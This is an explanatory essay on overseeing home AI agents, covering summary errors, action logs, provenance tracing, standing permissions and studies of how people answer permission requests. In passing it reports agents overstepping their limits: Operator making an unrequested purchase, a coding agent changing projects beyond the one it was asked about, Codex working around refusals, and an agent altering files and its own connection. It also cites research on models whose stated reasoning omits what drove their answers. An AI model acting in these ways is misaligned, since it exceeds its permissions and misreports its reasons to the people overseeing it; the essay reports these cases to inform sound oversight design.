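A language model might solve the problem of too many messages by summarising a day's events in a paragraph. Google sells a feature called Home Brief that does this. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, it summarises each day's events at home, and individual notifications include shorter AI-written descriptions. The system can also describe sounds such as breaking glass, screaming and barking. Home Brief summarises camera recordings, which are easier to misinterpret than a list of commands, but its problems are still a warning for any agent that reports on itself in prose.

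Soon after the October 2025 launch, users disagreed about how well Google Home's summaries worked. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) reports that some found them accurate, while others complained of ghost sightings and misidentified animals and objects. A reviewer at 9to5Google called the new descriptive alerts "invaluable" compared with the old generic ones, but wrote that the daily summary "doesn't always work".

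Some summaries reportedly included people who didn't exist. In Android Authority's *Google Home is hallucinating fictional identities* (2025), one user describes a summary in which "Michael" took out the trash. No Michael lived there, and the user had done it himself. Another user, a man living alone with one dog, read that "Sarah" had taken out the bins and walked her dogs. A third read that a friend had come over and vacuumed the living room.

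Nobody has verified these accounts, which came from a handful of users. Google told Android Authority that the features were in early access and that it was investing heavily in more accurate identification, partly by using customers' corrections. It has since updated the features. *Pets are family, too* (Diaz, 2026) reports a "Pet Memory" for the cameras, and *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports better recognition of familiar faces and sounds. Home Brief is probably more accurate now than the complaints suggest, but neither the complaints nor the announcements give an error rate.

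Even a small error rate in such a summary would matter if people used it to check an agent. Suppose the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and the summary misdescribes 2% of all actions. Out of 100 actions, about three would look wrong to a reader, and two of those would be mistakes in the summary. After investigating a few false alarms, the reader might reasonably ignore the agent's real mistake.

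Omissions from a summary are harder to catch. Google says that Home Brief picks out the day's important events, and a useful summary has to leave most things out. If the software has wrongly registered the house as empty, it would probably rate a thermostat turning itself down by three degrees on a weekday morning as unimportant and leave it out.

### When the agent gets the numbers wrong

The main objection to the decision rule is that agents don't know p or C. An agent can apply the rule correctly and still do harm if it is too confident or underestimates how much a mistake matters. In the benchmarks in the previous section, language models often acted on vague or impossible requests when they should have asked, which is a reason to worry about overconfidence.

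Xuan and colleagues' simulations show how unreliable such a judgement can be. They measured how often an assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matched what the simulated user would accept. An untuned model matched only 14% of the time, and training raised this to about 82%. But the trained assistant's score depended on which language model played the user. It scored 87.5% with GPT-4.1, which had also helped to create the training data, 54.6% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40.4% with Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant had learned what one simulated population would accept, and a real household might differ from that population as much as the other two models did.

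People's wishes are also hard to determine. ProAgent offered price comparisons to a participant who wanted them for electronics but not for cheap everyday items. Yang and colleagues also found that participants might accept a reminder to get up and move when they saw it, even if they had not marked that moment as one where they needed it. How likely someone is to want an action can depend on whether they have seen it done.

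The loss from a wrong estimate depends on the action. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that it should lower the heat, but is right only 60% of the time. It acts when it should have asked, which gives an expected value of 0.2 instead of 0.3, a loss of 0.1. Now suppose it is 99.9% sure that it should unlock the door, but is right only 98% of the time. Unlocking has an expected value of 1.96 − 4 = −2.04, while asking would have been worth 1.66, so the loss is 3.7. That is 37 times the loss from heating, even though the estimate was off by only about two percentage points instead of 30.

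Testing can't easily establish that a lock is reliable enough. To show with 95% confidence that it opens wrongly less than 0.15% of the time, a manufacturer would need about 2,000 independent unlockings without a mistake. A household that comes home four times a day would take more than a year to reach that number, and the result would no longer apply once somebody bought a new phone or the company updated the software.

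The usual answer is to set a fixed rule for each type of action, so that the agent doesn't have to estimate anything. It might always ask before unlocking a door, change the heating by up to two degrees and say so on the display, and switch off lamps silently. In this example, always asking about the lock incurs a penalty of at most 0.3 each time, for an unnecessary question, whereas trusting a slightly overconfident agent incurred a penalty of 3.7. Alexa follows such a rule when it suggests locking a door but leaves the decision to the customer.

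Fixed rules can still fit the theory. Horvitz notes that designers or users can set the thresholds directly, without calculating expected values, and LookOut let people do so. Any threshold they choose implies a judgement about harm. Suppose a household rates the benefit of turning down the heat in an empty house at 1 and the bother of a question at 0.3. If it lets its lock open silently at 99% confidence, it is acting as if a wrongly opened door were only 30 times as bad as turning down the heat is good. The household might choose a different threshold after seeing that number.

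Rules can also include amounts and times. The preferences in Xuan and colleagues' data include "Always ask before purchases over $50" and a request for delivery notices only after 6 p.m. on weekdays. A person can write such a rule in a minute and check later whether the agent followed it, whereas it is hard to check whether an agent's private estimate of 0.94 should have been 0.91.

Fixed rules ignore circumstances. Lowering the heating by two degrees may not matter to a healthy adult but could harm a newborn, and a lock that always waits for approval will keep paramedics outside until someone answers. An agent can still use its judgement to be more cautious than the rule requires, for example by asking about a small temperature change when it has conflicting evidence about who is home. Letting it be less cautious would bring back the problem the rules were meant to solve.

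Rules that require the agent to ask also work only if people consider their answers. Suppose that people who are tired of being asked approve half of the unlockings they should refuse. At 99% confidence, the value of asking falls from 1.68 to 0.68. Asking is still better than unlocking the door silently, but a household that wants considered answers about the door should keep its agent from asking about the lamps. An agent may also fail to ask, as OpenAI's Operator did when it bought the eggs, so the software that carries out the language model's commands should block any command to unlock a door until a person approves it.

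## What should an agent's record of its actions contain?

For several days after a family holiday, the technology journalist Stacey Higginbotham's lights came on by themselves at about six in the evening and seven in the morning. In *5 reasons why the 'smart home' is still stupid*, Higginbotham (2015) explains that she had linked her Philips Hue lights to her Nest thermostat so that they would go off whenever it switched to "away". But after more than a day on "away", the thermostat also began turning the lights on and off at random, and it didn't restore the old settings when the family came home.

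Higginbotham complained that there was "no place to see what the heck your house is doing". A list of device states would have been little help, because an entry such as "Bedroom light on, 7:00 a.m." would have recorded only what the couple could see from bed. A Wink hub, an Amazon Echo and several online rules also controlled devices in the house, and the list wouldn't have shown which of them was responsible.

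### A complete entry

A useful entry lets somebody who wasn't there work out what happened and reverse it. This one is for the cold bedroom described earlier, with some invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 January, 9:20 a.m. |
| Device | Hall thermostat (controls the whole house) |
| State before | Target 20°C |
| State after | Target 15°C, confirmed by the thermostat |
| Started by | The home agent, acting on its own inference |
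| Data relied on | Front door closed at 8:02; last movement in the hall at 8:15; no speech or switch use since. Estimated chance that the house is empty: 92%. No sensor upstairs. |
| Permission used | "Set away temperature" (15°C), which the account holder switched on on 9 November |
| People told | Nobody |
| How to undo | Turn the thermostat up. To prevent a repeat, switch off "Set away temperature" in the app. |

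The most useful words here are "No sensor upstairs". The readings alone are convincing evidence that the house was empty, but this note lets an account holder who remembers the night shift see at once how the mistake happened.

The record should use the state the device reports after the action, because a command can fail. Home Assistant's *State and state object* describes an "assumed_state" marker for devices whose current state is only assumed. Without such a marker, a log could show a water heater running when the heater had rejected the command, as happened in one of the benchmark tests.

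The "started by" field needs at least four possible values: a person, a rule, an agent or an outside company. The remedy for an unwanted action depends on which of these started it. A household can edit a rule, but the Houston family whose thermostat went up in 2021 needed to know that a company, EnergyHub, had done it and that they could leave its programme. The software has to record the origin when it sends the command, because the command that reaches the thermostat may not show whether it was requested or inferred.

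The permission field should show who gave permission, or "company default" if nobody did. A household can't assume that one of its members agreed to each automatic action. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, which also cover Alexa+, state that Hunches, "including some Automatic Actions, are enabled by default", although Amazon's set-up pages describe automatic Hunches as something a customer switches on.

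If an action can be undone only for a limited time, its entry should give the deadline. For example, Amazon refunds accidental purchases of digital content through Alexa only if the customer asks within seven days.

### Tracing a cause across devices

Higginbotham's lights came on because of a chain of events that began with the thermostat. *Fear and Logging in the Internet of Things* (Wang, Hassan and colleagues, 2018) surveyed the logs of several home platforms and found that none held enough to diagnose an attack. One platform's log could show that a camera detected motion at 11:13 and a light came on at 11:14, but nothing in the log connected the two events.

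The ProvThings system connects events in a provenance graph, a diagram that links each event to whatever led to it. For example, the graph might show that a kitchen light is on because a motion sensor sent a motion event to an app, which then sent the light an "on" command. To collect these links, ProvThings adds code to each app that records which data the app receives, what it derives from them and which commands result. It leaves out data that never reach a security-sensitive operation, such as unlocking a door or sending information over the internet.

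The researchers illustrate the method with an invented burglary in which a customer comes home to an open door and missing belongings. The graph links the unlock command on 1 May to an app that was supposed to lock the door, and then to an instruction that the app had fetched from an attacker's website on 1 April. A search from cause to effects shows that the app also sent a text message and requested its next instruction from the website.

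Wang and colleagues tested ProvThings on 26 attacks they had built from published examples. Two of the researchers worked out by hand what each attack's graph should contain, and ProvThings recovered every point and link. The graph for a simple unwanted unlocking had six points and five links. The graph for an attack that flashes lights to cause seizures had 173 points, far too many for most residents to read, so a household would need a summary, with the full graph available.

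ProvThings caused modest delays and needed little storage. In a simulator, it added 20.6% (about 75 milliseconds) to the time that 236 apps took to handle an event. In two tests with physical devices, it added about 5%. A home with 500 events a day would need 260 KB of storage a day, or about 95 MB a year.

ProvThings has limits that matter for an audit. It assumes that the devices and the company's cloud service are trustworthy, and it is designed for ordinary apps, whose code shows which data affect which command. A language model has no such code, so the graph can show that a model received 40 sensor readings and then lowered the heat, but not which readings led to that command.

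Home Assistant has a simpler way to follow causes. Each change carries a context, which contains an identifier, the user who started the change (if there was one) and the identifier of the parent context that caused it. Suppose a phone leaves the house and a rule responds by lowering the heating. The phone's change has context A. The rule gets context B, with A as its parent, and the thermostat's new setting also carries B. Anyone checking the thermostat can then trace the change from B to A and find the phone. A language-model agent should have its own login, because if it uses the account holder's, the context may name the account holder as the user.

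Home Assistant also keeps traces for automation rules, each a step-by-step record of one run. According to Home Assistant's *Testing automations*, a trace includes what triggered the rule, which conditions passed, what each action did and how the rule was written at the time, which matters if somebody has since edited it. Users can open the trace from the relevant entry in the Activity list. That would have given Higginbotham the place to look that she wanted.

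By default, though, Home Assistant keeps only the last five traces of each rule, and even a run that stops at the first condition counts as one of the five. If a heating rule runs every 15 minutes, the trace from 9:20 is gone by 10:35, before the night worker wakes at noon. Users can raise the limit only by editing the rule's text, because the visual editor has no field for it.

Contexts also don't identify the cause of every change. In the forum thread *Identify switch events that aren't triggered by an automation or direct interaction*, a Home Assistant user describes a switch that turned off twice in a day with no "triggered by" in the record. The blank suggests the change came from outside Home Assistant, perhaps from the device or its maker's service. A log should label such a change "cause unknown" so that nobody mistakes the missing cause for a recording error.

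### What Alexa and Google Home show

Amazon gives Alexa customers two histories. One contains their voice recordings and typed requests, with Alexa's responses. The other, Smart Home Device History, shows the status and use of connected devices over the past 30 days, and customers can request older data from Amazon. Amazon's description of the device history doesn't mention the cause of a change in a device's status.

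A patient customer could compare the two by hand. If the thermostat changed at 9:20 and nobody spoke to Alexa around that time, a voice request probably didn't cause it. The cause could still be a Hunch, a Routine or the thermostat's own schedule. It could also be a person at the dial, because Amazon may receive manual changes too.

In the Google Home app, the Activity list covers camera events, sounds such as breaking glass, and network problems. Users can filter it by device, event type and date. For linked services, the event types include "Permission changed" and "Data accessed", which would be valuable in any agent's log. But users need a paid subscription to see activity from other companies' lights and appliances. Google's description, like Amazon's, doesn't mention causes, though both companies may record more than they show.

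### Decisions to change nothing

An agent can also do harm by not acting, for example by leaving a heater on in an empty house. If the log contains only actions, a reader can't tell whether the agent considered turning the heater off or had stopped running.

*An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (Rezaee and Boccagno, 2026) presents a language-model agent that records both kinds of decision. The agent runs in Home Assistant and sends reminders meant to improve sleep. Each time it runs, it reviews 30 days of data on sleep, steps, phone use and television, then decides whether to add, change, keep or remove a reminder. Written instructions limit it to three reminders a day.

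The agent ran eight times in August 2026 on Rezaee's own data. It changed nothing in seven of those runs. In the other, it found that days with fewer steps tended to go with shorter sleep and added a reminder to take an afternoon walk. After each run it saved the dates and amount of data it had reviewed, any missing data, the pattern it had considered, the current reminders, its decision and reasons, and any changes or errors. Rezaee and Boccagno point out that these records make it possible to tell a run in which the agent chose to do nothing from one that failed.

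The test involved one person for one week, and the researchers did not measure whether the reminder improved sleep. The test does show that such a log is practical for an agent that decides once a day. An agent that reconsiders the heating every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, almost all of them to do nothing, and a person looking for the one that mattered could easily miss it. Home Assistant already solves part of this problem. Some of its triggers leave a trace when they detect a relevant change but don't start the rule, and the software stores these traces separately so that they never replace traces of real runs.

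### Can people trust the agent's reasons?

The sleep agent wrote its own explanations. Rezaee and Boccagno checked that it had saved them, but not whether they matched what had produced its decisions. As with the Alexa+ user's light, a fluent explanation may not give the real reason for an agent's action.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These percentages can't be applied to current home agents, because both models are old and answering a quiz differs from running a house.

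A household's log should therefore keep the agent's stated reason in a separate field, labeled as the agent's own account. Software separate from the agent should record the data the agent received, the commands it sent and what the devices reported back. Fowler learned of Operator's egg purchase from this kind of independent record, an alert from his card company.

The agent also shouldn't be able to edit this record. The sleep agent saved its own log and could change Home Assistant's rules, so a faulty run could in principle have damaged both. Agents do sometimes damage files. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports how ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions controlled them. One found that her agent had modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection, and she then restricted it to read-only access.

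Independent records can also be used to test an agent's stated reason for an action. Suppose the sleep agent's stated reason for adding the walking reminder was low step counts. Somebody could run the agent 20 times on the recorded data and 20 times with the step counts removed. If it adds the reminder about as often either way, the step counts were probably not the reason. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The test also requires the agent's exact instructions and model version, so the log should include both.

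### Protective visibility

Even a well-designed log can contain far more than anyone will read. Feng and colleagues propose a principle called protective visibility, under which users don't have to review everything an agent writes but can always inspect and correct two kinds of material. The first is what the agent has recorded about them, including its inferences and what it actually deletes when asked to forget something. The second is any action with consequences beyond the relationship between user and agent, such as a purchase, a public post or a message to someone else.

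The proposal draws on the interviews and on the code of 12 open-source projects, which the researchers read but didn't run. Several participants chose not to look at everything. One set up email partly so her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. Another rarely interfered with her companion's diaries, but stepped in when the companion revealed her occupation in a forum post.

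A home agent's record of its actions should include changes to what it has stored about the user, because it can make those changes unseen. Feng and colleagues describe an assistant called Sentient that resolves contradictions in its stored information while the user is away, after which its replies may change without explanation. If a home agent changes a stored preference from "likes the bedroom at 20°C" to "likes the bedroom at 17°C", the change has no effect in the house until the next cold night. It should therefore have its own log entry, with the old value, the new value and the evidence for the change.

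Almost everything a home agent does affects whoever else is in the house, whereas a companion's diary may concern only its user. The part of the record about outside consequences therefore needs to be broader for a home agent. For example, both the account holder and the person whose bedroom is cold should be able to correct an entry about the heating.

Feng and colleagues also recommend showing users which limits the software enforces, which are only instructions to the model, and which are defaults. For example, Sentient's program enforces quiet hours by holding back notifications. Another assistant, GAIA, has an instruction not to repeat offers the user has declined, but this limit holds only if the model follows the instruction. If the permission field in a home agent's log made this distinction, a household could see whether the software enforced "never unlock the door at night" or the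 model had only been instructed to follow it.

### The privacy cost

A log can also reveal sensitive information about a household. The example entry records when the account holder left and that the house has no sensor upstairs, both of which would be useful to a burglar. A few weeks of such entries would show when the household sleeps, who works nights and which mornings the house is empty. Someone inside the home, such as a controlling partner, could also misuse the log. Amazon presents its device history as a way to understand how devices are "used by members of your household".

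Storing the log at home keeps it away from the company that runs the service. Home Assistant's *Recorder* explains that the system writes its history to a database on the household's own machine by default. The household then has to maintain the machine, and a power failure erases any traces stored since the last restart. Even then, a device's manufacturer can keep its own records. Home Assistant also warns that a downloaded trace may include passwords and a person's location, so anyone who posts one on a forum to ask for help should remove these first.

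Short retention limits how much a thief or a curious relative can learn at once. Home Assistant deletes detailed history after 10 days unless the user changes the setting. Amazon lets customers have their device history deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months. Google keeps voice requests and similar activity in a user's account for 18 months by default, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. However, Feng and colleagues found that an assistant called Leon marks records as deleted but erases them only after a further period.

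But a short history can hide a repeated mistake. In the cold-bedroom example, the other adult is asleep at home on one weekday morning in ten. Suppose that these mornings fall at random and that somebody needs to see two of them in the log to recognise the pattern. Ten days contain about seven weekdays, so the chance of finding at least two is:

1 − 0.9^7 − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9^6 ≈ 15%

With 30 days of history, or about 21 weekdays, the chance rises to about 64%. In the invented burglary, the cause occurred a month before the door was open, so a 10-day log would have lost it. The sleep agent needed 30 days of data, three times Home Assistant's default, for the same reason. Storage is cheap enough to keep everything for years, so deciding how long to keep records is almost entirely a trade between privacy and the ability to find old causes.

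A less detailed log can ease that tradeoff if it keeps the right information. For dates older than its detailed history, Home Assistant draws graphs from long-term statistics. These save space, but a summary of temperatures doesn't explain why the heating went down. Coarse data can also reveal a household's routine, even without exact times or dates. When customers choose automatic deletion, Amazon may still keep aggregated information, such as that a thermostat is "usually turned down at night".

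For oversight, it would be better to make the times less precise and keep the reasons. After 30 days, the example entry could be shortened to "January: heating lowered on the inference that the house was empty; no sensor upstairs; overridden by hand". A burglar would learn much less from that, and the household could still recognise the mistake in April. Home Assistant also lets users exclude a sensor from the database, which suits a bedroom motion sensor that no agent uses. If an agent relies on that sensor, excluding it would remove the evidence for the agent's decisions, so the log should at least keep the sensor's name and what the agent concluded from it.

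## What should a standing permission allow?

"Set away temperature", the permission that led to the cold bedroom, suited an ordinary weekday. But it had no end date and no exception for a day when somebody was asleep upstairs, so the agent used it then too.

### Why consent weakens

People forget what they have agreed to. About a fifth of respondents to Energy Trust of Oregon's winter survey did not remember enabling a feature that had been adjusting their heating that season.

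The software also gains abilities. Amazon introduced its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in 2026, and by late October it could handle more than 100 kinds of task, according to *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026). A customer who was happy to let it answer product questions may never have considered whether it should change their subscriptions.

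Households also change, as when somebody has a baby, takes a night job or rents out the spare room. Suppose each month brings a 3% chance of a change that would make the account holder answer the permission request differently. The chance that the original answer still holds is 0.97^12 ≈ 69% after one year and 0.97^24 ≈ 48% after two.

The first request also tends to describe normal use, so people agree without picturing the worst case. Xcel's customers in Colorado could override their thermostats for six years before the company locked them. People can also give language-model agents much more access than a task needs. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to coding agents, then surveyed 115 others. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The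 agent changed other projects as well, which its permission allowed.

### The parts of a permission

A well-bounded permission sets limits that someone can check against the log afterwards. The two examples below use invented values. The first is for the house with the cold bedroom.

| Part | Heating | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| Devices or accounts | Hall thermostat | One supermarket account, one card |
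| Actions | Lower the target when the house seems empty, and restore it | Reorder from a list of 12 items; no substitutes, no new subscriptions |
| Range of values | At most 2°C below the last setting a person chose | At most two of each item; unit price at most 20% above the last one a person approved |
| Spending limit | No purchases; target never above 20°C | $60 an order and $150 a month, including delivery, fees and tip |
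| Hours | Weekdays, 8:30 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., when somebody can cancel |
| Expiry | 31 March | Six months after approval |
| Suspended when | Somebody changes the temperature by hand (for the rest of that day), or a sensor stops reporting | The household is away, or the last order hasn't arrived |
| How to revoke it | A button on the thermostat | A switch in the app, which also cancels pending orders |

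The grocery limit covers the whole bill because extras can more than double it, as they did with Operator's $13 eggs. A $20 limit on the food alone would have allowed that order.

The button on the thermostat is for people without the app, such as the night worker. Revoking a permission also has to remove the agent's login to the device or shop. Otherwise the household may think it has withdrawn its consent while the agent can still log in.

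Neither agent may change its own permission. The rule must be explicit because some assistants can now edit standing orders. Alexa for Shopping, for example, can pause a subscription or change how often a product arrives.

Expiry dates should add little work. A household with ten permissions, each renewed once a year, would answer fewer than one renewal question a month on average. The question should describe what the agent did under the permission, such as "Lowered the heat on 61 days; you reversed it on 4", because "Renew?" alone would invite an automatic yes.

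### A sick day

One Tuesday in February, the account holder is in bed with flu and the phone is on silent. The hall sensor detects nothing, and at 9:20 a.m. the agent concludes that the house is empty. It would have lowered the target from 20°C to 15°C under the old setting, but the new permission sets a minimum of 18°C. At 11 a.m. the account holder gets up, feels cold and turns the thermostat back to 20°C, which suspends the permission for the rest of the day.

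On Wednesday the account holder is still ill, and at 9:20 the agent lowers the heat again. The suspension was too short, because the reason someone stays home often lasts more than a day. A better condition would suspend the permission until somebody switches it back on. If everyone forgets, the household wastes some gas heating an empty house, which is less harmful than leaving a sick person cold every morning.

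Each condition should depend on something the software can measure or something a person in the house would do anyway, such as turning up the heat. A condition like "suspended when somebody is ill" would do nothing unless a person remembered to report the illness, because the agent has no way to detect it.

### A doubled price

The household last approved coffee at $9 a bag, and the price has now doubled to $18. The other items in this week's order come to $35, so the total would be $53, which is still under the $60 limit. But the limit on unit prices allows at most $10.80 for the coffee, so the agent leaves it out and asks the household.

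Tying that limit to the last price a person approved prevents repeated increases from compounding without approval. If the limit were "20% above the last price paid", each order would raise the starting point for the next. A price that rose 20% between orders would pass every time, and after four such increases the household would be paying 1.2^4 ≈ 2.07 times the original price without anyone having approved it. Using the price per kilogram also catches a bag that shrinks while its price stays the same.

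Leaving an item out of an order can do harm too. A family can manage without coffee for a few days, but not without infant formula, and most parents would rather pay double than run out. For essential items, the permission could allow a higher price and require the agent to tell someone the same day. For everything else, the agent should at least report what it left out.

### Enforcing the limits

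A written limit protects the user only as well as the software enforces it. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It uses a language model to read each tool's name and description and label what the tool can do, such as spend money or delete something. The program then applies the user's rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for that kind of action. If several rules apply, it follows the strictest.

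Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the share of missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so results might be better on a typical set. Even so, Yan considers the labelling too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

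The program also assesses a tool by its general abilities and ignores the values in a particular command, so it treats setting the thermostat to 18°C and setting it to 5°C as the same action. The heating permission therefore needs ordinary code that checks the temperature and rejects anything out of range. A list of permitted devices and commands is also safer than a list of forbidden kinds of action, because anything not on it, including an unfamiliar tool, is refused.

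An agent that is refused permission may also look for another way to reach its goal. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Users often want an agent to look for alternatives, for example when it can finish a job without reading a private file. But a household that forbids an agent to open the front door for a courier doesn't want it to open the garage instead. The permission should forbid the agent to let anyone in, and the software should prevent it from opening any door or gate that someone could enter through.

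### Google's rules for locks and outside agents

Google's policies for companies that connect devices to Google Home require a second verification before any command that would leave a device unsecured or out of action. Examples are disarming an alarm, opening a lock and switching a camera off. The person might have to confirm on a secured phone or enter a PIN. The rule requires asking each time for actions where a mistake could have serious consequences.

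The same policy lets developers of devices that connect through the cloud give customers the option to turn off the verification once they have set it up, as long as the wording is precise and clear. Klopfenstein (2021) announced this opt-out in *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions*, along with a template for the warning that developers should show.

A customer who opts out of the PIN replaces a check at every unlocking with a standing permission. Google's verification rule doesn't require that permission to be limited to certain hours, to expire, or to be suspended under any conditions. Someone who opts out because their hands are usually full of shopping also removes the PIN check at three in the morning. A better option would drop the PIN only at certain hours, or for a month at a time.

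Outside agents face a stricter rule on doors. On 16 September 2026 Google opened early access to Home MCP, which lets any agent that supports the Model Context Protocol connect to a Google Home. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a connected agent can reach every device and its event history but can't unlock doors. Google warns in its documentation that connecting an agent can result in "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

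Apart from the ban on unlocking, Home MCP grants very broad access. A person who connects an agent to it to ask how many loads of laundry they did this week also gives the agent access to the thermostat and the doorbell. Home Assistant, by contrast, lets the user choose which devices a language model can reach.

Access to the history should be a separate permission, because in a home, reading can be as sensitive as acting. One of Google's examples is a parent who asks what the children did when they got home and receives the video clips. An agent that can answer this can also detect when the children are home alone. Software practitioners, however, tend to regard read-only access as low-risk, and 98.1% of those who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions said they were more likely to grant it.

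Few households can use Home MCP so far. Early access is open to American subscribers to Google's $20-a-month plan, and setup involves creating a cloud project and configuring login credentials. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration. That saves a tedious half hour, but it means the agent helps set up its own access, so a person should check what access it requested before approving the request.

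Google doesn't appear to have changed Home MCP's limits since September. Its November updates to Google Home concerned other features, including home keys in Google Wallet and expanded automation controls, as Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*. In *From easier entry to smarter savings, here's what's new in Google Home*, Alexander (2026) announced keyless entry. Each new way to open a door is a reason to check that an existing ban on opening doors still covers every method.

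### Purchases without a fresh confirmation

Amazon's services require different amounts of confirmation, from a spoken "yes" for each voice purchase to none for smart reordering. In November 2025 Amazon also introduced automatic buying, in which a customer sets a target price and the shopping assistant orders the product if the price falls that far. The target protects the customer from a doubled price, but the assistant could still order something the customer no longer needs, such as a pushchair when a relative has already given the family one.

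Customers start each Alexa for Shopping task by asking for it, but some tasks change later purchases that happen without anyone asking. If Alexa mistook "every two months" for "every two weeks", the household would get about four times the deliveries it wanted. Sood doesn't report whether Alexa asks for confirmation before changing a subscription.

Signed mandates are meant to let the other parties to a sale check such permissions. A mandate records what the buyer has authorised and carries a digital signature, a code that others can verify but can't forge. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Google launched a scheme of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025.

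AP2's launch design covered two situations. If the buyer is present, the agent fills a cart and the buyer signs a mandate for those exact items and price. If the buyer will be absent, they sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price and a time limit, and the agent may buy only when those conditions are met.

For the coffee, the advance mandate might allow "one 500 g bag, up to $10.80, until 30 June". If the bag costs $18, the shop or payment company can refuse the sale even if the agent has misread its instructions. This improves on a card saved in a browser, which is all Operator needed to buy the eggs.

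But a signature can't make a vague permission precise. A mandate for "the weekly groceries, up to $60" would allow the $18 coffee. The signature shows only that somebody with access to the buyer's device approved the text, and they may not have read it. Whether the buyer has to pay for a mistaken order is a separate, legal question.

### How people answer permission requests

Yan tested standing rules on 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and related errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for these tasks. Yan calls the other seven overreach; they included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions.

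One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model reviewed the actions first and passed the doubtful ones to the person. A third group wrote four standing rules at the start, one each for spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked every time | Model reviews first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
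| Questions per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between them and the group that answered every question was still statistically significant, but the difference between them and the model-review group no longer was.

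The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in this group, they had approved 133 on the spot.

Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, against 40% in the group that answered every question. Part of this gap is a selection effect, because people who wrote "never" weren't asked and so couldn't refuse. But if their 31 automatic blocks are counted as refusals, the approval rate is still 58%. Perhaps people who wrote rules felt protected and read the questions less carefully. The experiment can't confirm this, though participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

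Some of the "overreach" was arguably helpful, since 88% of the group that answered every question let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% for that group and 61% for the group with standing rules, so the gap remains.

The private-information rule is the most worrying case for a household. No task in the simulated day required private information, so "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions without interfering with any task. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read private messages. They didn't know in advance what the assistant would request, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

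In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because this is their own assessment. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again.

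About 77% of respondents said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This further supports asking for permission rarely.

Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent, Claude Code. Both careful and careless users could produce this figure. If 7% of the requests were bad, careful users would approve 93%. If 20% were bad, users would be catching at most 7 of every 20 bad requests. An approval rate can't show how well users are judging requests unless someone also assesses the requests themselves.

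### Would households behave the same way?

Software practitioners can run an agent in an isolated environment and restore files from a backup, so a wrong approval often does them little harm. Most homes lack these safeguards, and a household can't undo a burglary or a lost night's sleep. This might make people at home more careful than practitioners about what they approve, at least when it involves doors.

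Other differences suggest the opposite. A practitioner who receives a request is usually at the computer, working on the task it concerns. An account holder may be in a meeting when a question about the heating arrives, and may not know who is at home. They may also be answering for other residents who haven't agreed to anything. Coding agents ask many questions in a working day, but a home agent might ask one a week, so people may tire of its questions more slowly.

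Yan's participants were closer to ordinary residents, but the study took them about 11 minutes, and nobody's money or messages were at stake. They also had only four broad categories to work with. Somebody who could write "up to $60 from this shop" might not need to choose "ask". Yan did not test rules that specific, so it is unclear whether the detailed permissions above would protect people better than the four simple ones did.

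### Ask, trust or widen

The most cautious arrangement is to **ask each time**. It blocked the most overreach in Yan's experiment, but still let 40% through in a short session when every question was new. Participants spent about eight seconds on each action, so answering for an agent that carries out 40 actions a day would take more than five minutes a day, or about 32 hours a year. Few people would keep reading the questions for that long. Asking each time makes sense for the few actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as unlocking a door to a visitor or buying something new.

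A household could instead **grant broad trust and review the results**. About half of the practitioners said they check an agent's work after it has finished. This can work well for software, because they can still discard a bad change. At home it suits lamps, blinds and small changes to the heating, but it fails if people stop checking, as most of the Nest owners did. As a compromise, Yan suggests that reversible actions start with a short countdown during which somebody can cancel. A countdown on the thermostat would help someone standing next to it, but not someone asleep upstairs.

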